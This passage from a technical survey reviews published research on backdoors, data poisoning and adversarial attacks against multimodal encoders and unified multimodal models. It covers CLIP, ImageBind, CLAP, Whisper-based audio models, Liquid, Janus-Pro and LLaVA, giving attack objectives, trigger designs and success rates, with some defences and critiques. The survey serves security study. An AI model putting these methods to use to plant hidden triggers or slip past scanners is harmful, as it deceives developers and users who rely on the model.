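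*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this kind of adaptation more thoroughly. The attacker simulates several steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet and jointly optimises the weights and a faint trigger, so that the trigger works on the simulated fine-tuned model while the released model behaves like a clean one. The victim then adapts CLIP with LoRA on 16 photos per class.

On five datasets that the attacker had not used, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before adaptation and at least 99.1% afterwards. An older CLIP backdoor kept 74% to 98% of its success rate, in absolute terms, and BadNets 4% to 64%. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of adapting the model on Caltech101, a set of object photos:

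| What the victim trains | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| LoRA matrices | 93.8% | 99.5% |
| Bias terms only | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Prompts only | 90.3% | 94.1% |
| Normalisation layers only | 92.5% | 99.0% |

In this second set of tests, the attacker had used other classes from Caltech101 itself, so the 96.5% doesn't show that the backdoor survives full fine-tuning on an unfamiliar dataset. Without the simulated fine-tuning in the attack, the trigger still worked 94.3% of the time after LoRA, but it also worked 85.0% of the time before LoRA. The simulation therefore did more to hide the backdoor than to help it survive.

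Li, Wang and colleagues say the attack needs no prior knowledge of the victim's task. But the target was the first class in each dataset, and the paper doesn't explain how an attacker with only ImageNet would select, for example, the first class in a flower dataset. If the attacker has to choose the concept in advance, this is a target-class attack. The paper reports no flip rates, but most of these datasets have about a hundred classes or more, so images that would get the target label anyway probably account for little of the 99%. As with Poison-then-Hide, testing the trigger on an unaltered encoder after adaptation would be more informative.

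### Backdoors that leak training data

Some attackers want to learn about the victim's private data rather than cause wrong answers. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has an image and tries to find out whether the victim trained on it. Models tend to be more confident about their training examples, so high confidence suggests that the image was one of them.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made this clue stronger by altering the pre-trained model. They chose 1,000 target images and trained CLIP to be as wrong as possible about them while keeping its accuracy on other images. A victim who fine-tunes on some of the targets corrects the model's errors on those images but leaves larger errors on the rest. The attacker then queries the finished model and compares its confidence on each target to infer which ones the victim used.

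The table shows the share of training images that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the images outside the training set.

| Victim's data and training | Original CLIP | Altered CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full fine-tuning | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| ImageNet, linear probing | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 2.6% | 13.1% |

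If 500 of the 1,000 targets were in the ImageNet training data, the attacker would correctly identify about 250 after full fine-tuning and wrongly flag about 5 others. The victim would be unlikely to notice, since the attack lowered accuracy only from 75.0% to 74.8%. Linear probing leaked less but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. In a test on language models, LoRA also leaked much less than full fine-tuning (32.6% compared with 87.4%). Training more of the model, which erases many ordinary backdoors, made this attack more effective.

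Wen and colleagues' attack needs no trigger or target class, but it is not encoder-only. The attacker has the candidate images and their labels, and uses another tenth of the dataset to preserve the model's accuracy.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), whose paper *Privacy Backdoors* shares its main title with Wen and colleagues' paper, report that an attacker who alters a model's weights before fine-tuning can reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples without already having them. According to Wen and colleagues, this attack requires access to the fine-tuned model's weights, while their own requires only its outputs. Feng and Tramèr also attacked models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. They found that a backdoored model can leak nearly as much as the formal guarantee allows, so it is unsafe to choose a loose guarantee in the expectation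 that real attacks will leak much less.

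## Attacks on embedding spaces shared by several modalities

CLIP puts images and text in one embedding space. AudioCLIP adds sound, and Meta's ImageBind adds sound, thermal images and other kinds of input, or modalities. Each modality has its own encoder, and contrastive training places a photo of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking near one another. ImageBind's training pairs all include an image, so none pair sound with text, but sound and text embeddings still align because training matched both to images.

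A component built on a shared embedding space receives only a vector, with no label for its modality. The image generator BindDiffusion can therefore generate an image from a sound. PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind vectors as input, can answer questions about sounds even though its developers tuned it only on images and text. However, it sometimes describes a sound as if it were a picture.

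### How an adversarial illusion works

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, make an image or sound that people perceive normally but that the encoder places next to an input of the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker has a photo of a dog and wants systems to treat it as a violin:

1. Compute the vector of the target text y, "A photo of a violin", with the text encoder.
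2. Compute the vector of the altered photo x + δ with the image encoder.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors.
4. Take a step of projected gradient descent to raise the similarity, and return to step 2.

The objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;1-\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x+\delta),\,f_{\text{text}}(y)\big)$$

The researchers ran this for up to 7,500 rounds on 100 ImageNet photos, each with a random target. These are the averages for ImageBind:

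| Largest change to a colour value | Similarity to the target text | Photos classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1 step | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4 steps | 0.87 | 100% |
| 16 steps | 0.96 | 100% |

Unaltered photos have an average similarity of only 0.29 to their correct labels, so the altered photos are far closer to the wrong text than unaltered photos are to the right text. A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16°. Another label can be closer to the photo than the target is only if it lies within twice that angle of the target, which means a similarity to the target of at least 2 × 0.96² − 1, or about 0.84. If no other label is that similar to the target, a classifier that picks the nearest label will pick the target, "violin".

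The error carries over to other components because the photo reaches them only as a vector. Lei and colleagues' threat images used the same principle, but their attacker could not tell which label the spider would get. Here the attacker writes the intended meaning as a sentence and needs no picture of it. A sentence can serve as the target even if the victim's application doesn't accept text, such as an app that takes photos and describes them aloud.

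### Results with the encoder's weights

The table shows how often the attacker's target came first. In the generation tests, a separate model judged the output.

| Task | Encoder | Largest change | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos | ImageBind | 4 steps | 0% | 100% |
| Classifying photos | AudioCLIP | 4 steps | 1% | 100% |
| Classifying thermal images (two classes) | ImageBind | 8 steps | 32% | 100% |
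| Classifying sounds | ImageBind | 0.05 | 1% | 100% |
| Classifying sounds | AudioCLIP | 0.05 | 0% | 99% |
| Finding a sound's caption | ImageBind | 0.05 | 0% | 99% |
| Finding a sound's caption | AudioCLIP | 0.05 | 0% | 99% |
| Generating an image | ImageBind | 16 steps | 0% | 64% |
| Generating text | ImageBind | 16 steps | 0% | 68% |

The two budgets of 0.05 for sound aren't comparable, because the attack alters a spectrogram for ImageBind and the raw waveform for AudioCLIP.

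The 64% for image generation partly reflects the generator's own weakness, since a classifier recognised only 42% of the images BindDiffusion produced from unaltered photos. The target was among the classifier's top five answers for 92% of the attacked images. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same rates, 62% and 90%, before applying a defence that purifies the image.

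The text result is weaker evidence of control. All the images had the same target, "A criminal with a gun", and GPT-4o judged only whether PandaGPT's answer described anything unsafe. The 68% figure (64% in the paper's running text) therefore doesn't measure how often the answers mentioned a gun or a criminal.

The altered photos had little effect on an ordinary image classifier with a different encoder. It labelled 77% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the originals, and never chose the attacker's target.

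### Without the encoder's weights

Zhang, Jha and colleagues also computed illusions on public OpenCLIP models and tested them on ImageBind and AudioCLIP. ImageBind is based on a CLIP model with a Vision Transformer, and AudioCLIP on one with a ResNet. Illusions computed on the OpenCLIP transformer succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind but 1% on AudioCLIP. Those computed on the OpenCLIP ResNet succeeded 88% of the time on AudioCLIP and 0% on ImageBind. Illusions optimised on both OpenCLIP models together succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP.

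The AudioCLIP figures come from a partially trained version that its developers released for compatibility with CLIP. The illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version, apparently because fine-tuning had moved its encoder too far from CLIP. Full fine-tuning of DINOv2 similarly stopped Pulfer and colleagues' attack.

An attacker who can only send inputs to an encoder and read back the vectors can use random search, keeping the changes that bring the image closer to the target. In the tests, the search also used a list of the other possible labels, and the researchers normally stopped it once the image fooled the classifier, so this attacker needs to know something about the task. The search succeeded on 98% of images with ImageBind, after about 19,000 queries each, and on 100% with AudioCLIP, after about 4,100.

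The search succeeded 30% of the time against Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding service. Starting from illusions computed on the OpenCLIP models raised this to 42%, although only 3% of those illusions worked before any search. Titan's test set had just 50 images, so the improvement amounts to about six more successes. At Amazon's prices, the queries cost \$1.26 per image without the OpenCLIP illusions and \$1.08 with them, or about \$4.20 and \$2.60 per success. The researchers treated Titan as a black box but used their own classifier, so the test shows that the service's vectors can be manipulated but doesn't establish what would happen in a customer's product.

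### When a close match is not enough

A generator is harder to control than a classifier because it uses more of the detail in the vector. Captions were harder to control in the BadVision tests for the same reason. The query attack on ImageBind stopped at an average similarity of 0.26, which was enough for 98% success in classification, but none of the images that BindDiffusion generated from those vectors had the target as its top label. Continuing to 100,000 queries raised the similarity to 0.37 and the generator's success rate to 38%.

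Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared embedding space, an effect called the modality gap. Moving an image's vector towards a sentence's vector can therefore put it in a region where a component trained on images had few training examples.

*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CrossFire, which avoids the gap between text and image vectors by turning the target sentence into a picture with an image generator and then aiming at that picture's vector. With changes of up to 16 steps on ImageNet photos, BindDiffusion drew the target 98% of the time, compared with 51% when the attack aimed directly at the sentence. The 98% may not hold for other targets, because every photo had the same target, "A huge tiger", and the judge chose among only ten animals.

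Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, aim at the sentence but try to stay on the image side of the gap. If u is the altered image's vector, v the target's, and ĝ the direction from the average image to the average text, their attack maximises

$$\cos(u,v)+\lambda\,(v-u)\cdot\hat g$$

The second term grows as u moves back towards the images. λ is chosen so that, on average, attacked images lie as far along ĝ as clean ones, which requires only the encoder. The table gives the highest success rate across the similarity levels tested. For captions, an attack succeeds if the target is among the ten classes, out of 1,000, closest to the caption.

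| Task | Encoder | Similarity alone | GapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | OpenCLIP | 100% | 100% |
| Captions, model trained on COCO | OpenCLIP | 44.0% | 57.4% |
| Captions, model trained on web images | OpenCLIP | 55.7% | 64.9% |
| Image generation | ImageBind | 81% | 90% |
| Image retrieval | ImageBind | 63% | 53% |

Replacing ĝ with a random direction gave worse captioning results than leaving the term out, so the direction itself matters. It is less clear why it helps. Sawai and Zhou's attack on a captioner trained on text vectors succeeded 72.0% of the time from the image side and 57.4% from the text side, the opposite of what would be expected if captioners simply preferred vectors like their training data. Sawai and Zhou allowed a generous budget of 32 colour steps and picked the best similarity level after seeing the results, which an attacker without access to the victim's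 system cannot do.

An illusion's success also depends on how the target is worded. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows an illusion that ranks first for the search "A photo of an elephant" but drops sharply for "A walking elephant". An attacker who guesses the concept but not the user's words may therefore fail. Illusions can also be detected. On LanguageBind, which aligns every modality to text, four standard anomaly detectors placed them, on average, in roughly the most suspicious 1% of inputs.

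Their own attack, Proxy Targeted Attack, aims at several wordings while keeping the vector near ordinary images. They prove that these two aims conflict. If the attacker could place the vector anywhere, the smallest possible average squared distance to the likely wordings would be

$$\big(\max\{\|\Delta\|-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\}\big)^2+\sigma_T$$

Here ‖Δ‖ is the width of the modality gap, β is the largest average squared distance from ordinary images that the detector allows, and σ_S and σ_T are the spreads of the images and the wordings. If the gap is 0.8 and β − σ_S is 0.25, the vector can move a distance of 0.5 towards the average wording. It stays 0.3 short, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the unavoidable σ_T. In practice, the attack moved the average suspicion rank to between 22% and 71% in classification, but only to between 3% and 9% in retrieval.

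The most extensive tests of newer shared spaces assume a more knowledgeable attacker. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, then tried to repair them with small added heads. Perturbations of up to 2/255 reduced LanguageBind's accuracy from 75.4% to 7.0% on photos, from 71.5% to 0.4% on one set of videos and from 94.7% to 10.9% on sounds. UniBind's accuracy on 3D shapes fell from 71.8% to zero. These attacks are task-specific because they use the attacked model's class vectors and the correct labels. The results show that inputs other than images are fragile too, but they don't measure how well an attacker with only the encoder would do.

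### Speech and sound encoders

Audio assistants often combine a public speech encoder with a private language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, which uses OpenAI's Whisper encoder. They encoded a synthesised spoken command, then searched for one perturbation that makes the encoder's vectors for any recording match those for the command, frame by frame. The search needs no gradients from the language model, so each step ran 3.7 times as fast as a step of an attack through the whole system.

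They tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three datasets that the search had not used. On average, the model transcribed the recording as "Unlock the door" 92.6% of the time, "I will delete your data" 91.5% and "Hey Qwen" 72.8%. Random noise never worked. For the first two commands, the transcript had to match exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", common misspellings such as "quinn" also counted. The tests measured transcription, so they don't show that the model would carry out the commands. The paper nevertheless concludes that safety measures in or after the language model are insufficient. *SoundBreak* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that pushes a sound's vectors away from their original values. It measures those vectors after the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, so the attacker needs access to that layer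 as well as the encoder.

Many systems use CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, for sounds other than speech. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) assume an attacker who knows only that the victim depends on some version of CLAP. They optimised three attacks on four public CLAP models: adversarial illusions, which move a sound's embedding towards that of a target text; a perturbation that moves it towards the average embedding of the target's sounds; and ConceptAttack, which generates a new sound. Given a dog's bark, ConceptAttack might generate a bark from a different dog that CLAP encodes as a gunshot. At least one of two unrelated audio models must still recognise the new sound as a bark.

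The first figure in each cell is the share of correct answers that the attack changed, and the second is the share of sounds that got the attacker's label, one of 50 classes.

| System and its encoder | Illusions | Perturbation | ConceptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo (public CLAP, frozen) | 44.8%, 0.1% | 71.2%, 26.5% | 88.0%, 45.4% |
| Pengi (CLAP-type encoder, fine-tuned) | 30.2%, 2.8% | 49.8%, 14.3% | 86.2%, 31.8% |
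| Audio Flamingo 2 (separately trained CLAP) | 8.6%, 1.3% | 18.3%, 3.3% | 69.2%, 8.2% |

Illusions produced the attacker's label at least 80% of the time on the public CLAP models, but only 0.1% of the time on Audio Flamingo, which uses one of those models unchanged. EnCLAP, a captioning system, also keeps a public CLAP model frozen, but its captions for attacked sounds matched the attacker's text as closely as its captions for clean sounds matched the correct text. Even when systems use the same kind of frozen encoder, the components after it can determine whether the output has the meaning the attacker chose.

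ConceptAttack has an advantage, but it also has more freedom because it doesn't have to preserve a particular recording. Nobody has yet tested whether human listeners still recognize its barks as barks. For the classification tests, its objective also used the names of the dataset's classes, even though the paper assumes "no knowledge of the task".

Light fine-tuning gave little protection against ConceptAttack. Torp and colleagues trained five copies of a public CLAP model for 20 more passes on captioned sounds, and the attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 82.1%. This training kept CLAP's original objective and a low learning rate, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if a victim retrained the encoder for a different task. Some of the generated sounds also worked when played through the air. Audio Flamingo 2 gave the attacker's label 18% to 19% of the time after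 a small loudspeaker played the sounds outdoors in Hollywood and an iPhone recorded them.

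## Backdoors in unified multimodal models

A unified multimodal model processes text and images with the same weights, whereas models like ImageBind use a separate encoder for each kind of input and map them all into one embedding space. Many unified models can also generate both text and images in one response. A single backdoor in the shared weights might therefore affect every task, including text-to-image generation. So far, researchers have demonstrated only parts of such a backdoor, on different models and with different assumptions about the attacker.

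### One stream of tokens

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which stand for words or parts of words. Many unified models also process images as tokens. An image tokenizer divides an image into small regions and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. According to *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), DeepSeek's Janus-Pro generates an image as 576 tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries. Each token takes 14 bits, so an image takes about a kilobyte.

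The model then predicts the sequence one token at a time:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The same weights predict both text and image tokens. Each new token joins the context for later ones, so the text that follows an image depends on that image. A trigger that changes the image can therefore change the text as well.

Unified models differ in how many components text and images share. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes Liquid as fully unified because it adds image tokens to a language model's vocabulary and needs no separate encoder. Janus-Pro uses codebook tokens only for the images it generates. A separate SigLIP encoder processes the images a user uploads, according to *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026). In that paper's LoRA experiments, 72 of the added adapters never changed,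 because neither writing poems nor generating pictures from captions required encoding an uploaded image. A backdoor in that encoder would presumably have survived both kinds of training.

Some unified models, such as BAGEL, generate images from continuous values instead of codebook tokens. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) reports that whether a unified model can use a new concept across tasks depends on where the concept enters the model. The same may be true of a backdoor, so shared weights don't guarantee that it will affect every task.

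### The OFA study

Yuan and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023 with OFA, a model that users direct with written instructions. A user might ask what an image describes, or whether a sentence is positive or negative, and OFA answers in words.

The attacker is a third party who has the released model's weights and the public pre-training data. They poison the model and publish the altered copy. They can't influence the victim's fine-tuning, and they don't know the victim's tasks, data or even modalities. Nominally, this is an encoder-only attacker.

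Yuan and colleagues used OFA-tiny and two classification datasets: CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photos in ten classes, and SST-2, with 67,349 training sentences labelled positive or negative. They poisoned 20% of the data (10,000 photos or about 13,500 sentences). The photo trigger was either a Hello Kitty picture blended in at 20% strength or a red square in the lower right corner. The sentence trigger was the rare string "cf" at a random position. They labelled all poisoned photos "airplane" and all poisoned sentences "negative".

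| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after | Baseline | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 91.35%, 91.23% | 10.35% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 91.35%, 91.68% | 10.35% | 85.13% |
| SST-2, "cf" | 95.32%, 94.17% | 50.91% | 100.00% |

The triggers worked, and clean accuracy hardly changed. But the 20% poisoning rate is 2,000 times the rate Carlini and Terzis used to plant a backdoor in CLIP, so success was much easier to achieve.

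The experiment also doesn't test the attacker the paper describes. Yuan and colleagues took the poisoned examples from the same two tasks they later tested and fixed the target labels in advance, so in practice this is a target-class attack. "Airplane" would be a meaningless target for a victim who uses OFA to answer questions about X-rays. The paper reports no test in which the attacker poisons one dataset and the victim fine-tunes on another.

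The two modalities also had separate triggers, a blended picture for images and "cf" for text, and "cf" wasn't tested in a photo. The results therefore show that an attacker can backdoor OFA through images and through text, but they don't show that one backdoor can cover both.

Yuan and colleagues call their work "proof-of-concept level research" and leave an attack that is independent of task and modality to future work. In a poster on the same study, they suggest that such an attack might use the model's unified vocabulary or its task instructions.

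### From a word to an image to a text

Braun and colleagues used the shared vocabulary in an attack they call ToBAC (Token by Token Backdoor Attack). For example, if a user asks a poisoned model for a picture of "a bus shelter with a cool poster" and accompanying text, the word "cool" triggers the backdoor.

1. The trigger leads the model to generate image tokens that show someone smoking.
2. These tokens join the context for the text.
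3. The smoking scene acts as a second trigger, and the model writes a message that promotes smoking and includes a link.

The attacker trains the model separately on two mappings, from the trigger word to the poisoned image and from the poisoned image to the poisoned text, and never has to train it on the whole sequence.

In the data-poisoning version, the attacker can only contribute training examples. Braun and colleagues used an image generator to insert a symbol into ordinary scenes, and a language model to write matching prompts and messages. They mixed 100 poisoned pairs with 9,900 clean ones and fine-tuned the unified model with LoRA, training a number of parameters equal to about 1% of the model's total. This setup represents a developer who fine-tunes a public model on scraped data. Braun and colleagues didn't test poisoned pre-training data or full fine-tuning, but they expect these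 to be at least as vulnerable.

In the weight-tampering version, the attacker trains the model and publishes it. A frozen copy of the clean model serves as a teacher. The teacher receives a prompt that names the target, such as "a bus shelter with a McDonald's poster", while the model under attack (the student) receives the same prompt with the trigger word "tasty" instead. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{hook}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_j(\cdot\mid\text{target})\,\|\,p_j(\cdot\mid\text{trigger})\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_j\,\|\,p_j\big)\Big]$$

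where m is the number of image tokens and p*_j and p_j are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the j-th token. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The second term compares the two models without a prompt. Half the time, an ordinary prompt replaces the trigger prompt in the first term, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour.

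A second loss creates the link from image to text:

$$L_{\text{link}}=-\lambda\log p(\text{poisoned text}\mid\text{poisoned image})-(1-\lambda)\log p(\text{clean text}\mid\text{clean image})$$

Braun and colleagues set λ to 0.05. The weight-tampering version needs no outside pictures, but the teacher has to be able to generate the target. The teacher couldn't generate a recognisable anarchy symbol or the made-up pear logo that the researchers had used for data poisoning, so they chose other targets for weight tampering. A real attacker could supply pictures instead.

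The evaluation used 1,000 prompts for each combination. Google's Gemini 2.5 checked each image for the target, and a keyword search checked the text. The figures are success rates for the image, the text, and both together.

| Trigger and target | Liquid: image, text, both | Janus-Pro: image, text, both |
|---|---|---|
| Data: "proud", rainbow flag | 58.8%, 79.2%, 48.4% | 91.0%, 98.9%, 90.3% |
| Data: "freedom", anarchy symbol | 59.4%, 94.8%, 57.2% | 78.9%, 99.8%, 78.8% |
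| Data: "smart", pear logo | 32.8%, 69.6%, 28.3% | 21.7%, 32.4%, 20.3% |
| Weights: "proud", rainbow flag | 58.2%, 93.4%, 57.8% | 41.3%, 88.2%, 35.0% |
| Weights: "cool", smoking | 68.4%, 78.2%, 65.1% | 45.3%, 69.6%, 39.4% |
| Weights: "tasty", McDonald's | 45.8%, 82.6%, 43.3% | 48.9%, 78.3%, 41.1% |

The baseline is 0%, both for unpoisoned models and for poisoned models without the trigger. Weight tampering has an average joint success rate of 55% on Liquid and 38.5% on Janus-Pro. Data poisoning averages 63.1% on Janus-Pro and 44.6% on Liquid. The paper's abstract gives the higher average for each version of the attack.

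Human raters sometimes judged the attack less successful than Gemini did. When the attack targeted only images and used a Greek letter that looks like "o" as the trigger, Gemini detected McDonald's branding in 45.4% of the images Liquid generated, while human raters clearly saw it in 30.1%. For the smoking target, the rate from human raters was higher than Gemini's.

The trigger word doesn't need to be related to the target. When the target was smoking, the trigger "pillow" gave a joint success rate of 66.2% on Liquid, compared with 65.1% for "cool". Common words are also hard to filter. None of four prompt security scanners flagged more than 6% of prompts with a trigger word.

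A careful victim might notice some loss of quality. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture, Liquid's score fell from 79.3 to about 75 after weight tampering, and Janus-Pro's fell by 1 to 2.5 points.

### Does the image carry the backdoor?

Braun and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the second link. In one variant, they trained the model to go directly from the trigger word to the poisoned text, without an image. With data poisoning and the rainbow flag as the target, joint success fell from 48.4% to 14.8% on Liquid and from 90.3% to 22.7% on Janus-Pro. In another, they linked the poisoned text to arbitrary images. Joint success was then 36.2% on Liquid and 58.8% on Janus-Pro, but the backdoor also activated on 11.0% and 13.3% of prompts without the trigger. Linking the text to the poisoned image therefore makes the attack stronger and more selective.

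An uploaded picture can also activate the backdoor. Braun and colleagues collected 300 new images with the anarchy symbol, some from the web and some from an image generator, and gave them to a poisoned Janus-Pro without any trigger word. The model wrote the attacker's text for 84% of them. A user who uploads a photo of graffiti with the symbol could therefore activate the backdoor by accident.

Other results fit the explanation less well. With the anarchy symbol on Liquid, the poisoned text appeared in 94.8% of responses, 57.2% with a recognisable symbol and 37.6% without one. Braun and colleagues suggest that partial traces of the symbol are enough to activate the text, even when the classifier can't detect the symbol. But the trigger word is still in the context when the model writes the text, so it may also have a direct effect.

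A shared token stream makes the chain possible but doesn't ensure that it works. The chain mostly failed on Anole, another unified model. Data poisoning achieved joint success of 15.4% with the rainbow flag and 0.8% with the anarchy symbol. After weight tampering with smoking as the target, the image attack succeeded in 18.7% of responses and the text attack in 14.6%, but both succeeded in only 3.2%. If the two were independent, both would succeed about 2.7% of the time (0.187 × 0.146), so the image had little influence on the text.

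The attack's success depends on both the share of data poisoned and the length of training. On Liquid, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack targeting the anarchy symbol never succeeded after 20,000 training steps but succeeded 37.2% of the time after 100,000. With 10% poisoned, it succeeded 86.4% of the time after 20,000 steps, but the symbol also appeared for 5.7% of ordinary prompts.

ToBAC's attacker has the level of knowledge described in the task-family row. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data or classes, but assumes the model will generate an image and then write about it, and the tests use the same sequence. The tests use the poisoned models without further fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the chain would still work after a victim fine-tuned them.

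In *The Poisoned Conversation*, the same group (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) poisons a unified model so that when a user mentions something private, for example about money or politics, the model hides a watermark in unrelated images it generates later in the same chat. The user can't see the watermark, but an attacker who obtains such an image can recover the private information from it. The target models generate images by diffusion instead of token by token, so a backdoor triggered in conversation can affect image generation without a shared codebook.

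### Training on pairs in both directions

Developers might also be able to defend against the data-poisoning version of ToBAC by looking for images that appear in both text-to-image and image-to-text training pairs. They usually train unified models on different pairs for each direction, but the poisoned data uses the same image in both, as the output for the trigger prompt and as the input for the poisoned text.

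The defence uses every pair in both directions, choosing one at random each time. The model then sometimes learns to describe the poisoned image with the harmless-looking trigger prompt, which conflicts with the attacker's text. Braun and colleagues tested this on Liquid:

| Trigger and target | Joint success, ordinary training | Joint success, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| "proud", rainbow flag | 48.4% | 0.0% |
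| "freedom", anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 2.4% |
| "smart", pear logo | 28.3% | 7.8% |

POPE scores stayed about the same or rose slightly, and a standard measure of image quality got slightly worse. Conflicting descriptions may not explain the whole effect. A model that has learned two equally common texts for one image might produce each about half the time, which would leave far more than 2.4%. Reversing pairs also gives the model fewer examples of each original link, which may also have weakened the backdoor. The paper gives only the joint rates for this test, which don't show how often the trigger still changed the image.

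Some developers already train this way. According to Braun and colleagues, Chameleon's training used both directions equally, Liquid's reversed about 20% of the pairs, and many other models are trained on entirely separate datasets for the two directions. The defence can't help someone who downloads a model with altered weights. Braun and colleagues note that it also leaves backdoors within a single modality in place.

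### Activating a text backdoor with an image

ToBAC's attacker plans the route between modalities in advance. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether someone can add a route later without changing the model. They call this backdoor infection. The models they study take images and text as input but write only text, so they are less unified than Liquid. The two modalities share the hidden space where the language model processes them.

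In models like LLaVA, a vision encoder and a small projector turn an image into a list of vectors of the same kind as word embeddings. The language model receives both in one sequence. Suppose an earlier attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model insult the user whenever the word "OpenAI" appears. The language model reacts to the vector for that word, and perhaps it would react in the same way if the vector came from an image. The second attacker therefore looks for a change δ to the image x that maximises

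$$S_{\tau}\big(\pi(\varepsilon(x+\delta))\big)$$

where ε is the vision encoder, π is the projector, τ is the trigger's embedding and S measures how closely the image's vectors match it. This search needs gradients only from the encoder and projector, not the language model. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, that made each gradient step about 22 times cheaper.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that such an image exists if the encoder and projector can be inverted and the trigger works regardless of where its vector comes from. Both assumptions are strong. The researchers acknowledge that real encoders usually can't be inverted, and an encoder may never produce a vector that matches a particular word. The proof therefore helps explain the idea but provides little evidence of how often it works.

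Wang, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families by LoRA training on text alone. They combined four kinds of trigger with four behaviours, such as refusing requests. In the main tests, they gave the model a plain black or white image and replaced 10% of the image's vectors with the trigger's embedding, without altering the image itself. The table gives refusal rates with a black image and one kind of trigger. It also includes Llama 3.2, which they tested as a contrast.

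| Model | No trigger | Trigger vectors in the image | Trigger in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 5.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 2.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| InternVL-3 (14B) | 16.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral (7B) | 6.5% | 51.5% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna (7B) | 3.5% | 4.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 10.0% | 9.5% | 98.0% |

The Llama 3.2 result is the most informative in the table. The model uses cross-attention, which keeps image vectors out of the text sequence, and inserting the trigger had almost no effect on it in any test. This supports the explanation that the backdoor crosses between modalities because they share one sequence, although the result comes from only one model.

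The kind of trigger matters as much as the model. On Gemma 3 (4B), each of the four triggers caused refusals at least 98.5% of the time in text, but as image vectors they did so 100%, 55.0%, 18.0% and 6.5% of the time. The language model evidently responds to some trigger vectors differently depending on where they appear.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also report that infection improved the success rate on Gemma 3 by up to 330%. An increase that large is possible only where the text trigger had added no more than about 30 percentage points, so it is due more to a weak original backdoor than to a powerful image.

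The more realistic test changed the pixels of ordinary photos, since a user can't replace vectors inside the model by uploading a picture. It used 100 photos for each of eight backdoored models, with up to 500 search steps per photo. The baseline was a general search that uses gradients from the whole model and doesn't need to know the trigger.

| Model | Photos solved by infection | Photos solved by general search |
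|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna (13B) | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 (8B) | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), refusal | 4 | 0 |
| Three others | 0 | 0 |

Infection worked on five of the eight models, though on two of those it solved only 4 of 100 photos. General search worked on three. Over all 800 attempts, infection solved 30% and general search 24%. The first test was much easier on Gemma 3. With the same kind of trigger, replacing the model's image vectors caused refusals every time, but changing real pixels solved only 4% of photos.

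The attacker also needs a model that already has a backdoor, access to its weights, and knowledge of the original trigger and its effect. An attacker with these could often just type the trigger. Infection would mainly help an attacker who controls the image but not the text, such as someone who posts a picture that another person later asks the model about.

One result suggests that a backdoor can carry over to a different task. Wang, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors with text-only examples, then asked the models to describe photos. On the Mistral version of LLaVA, inserting trigger vectors raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100% for one trigger but had no effect for another. Refusal makes sense as a response to almost any request, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's labels.

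### Planting a backdoor in the connector

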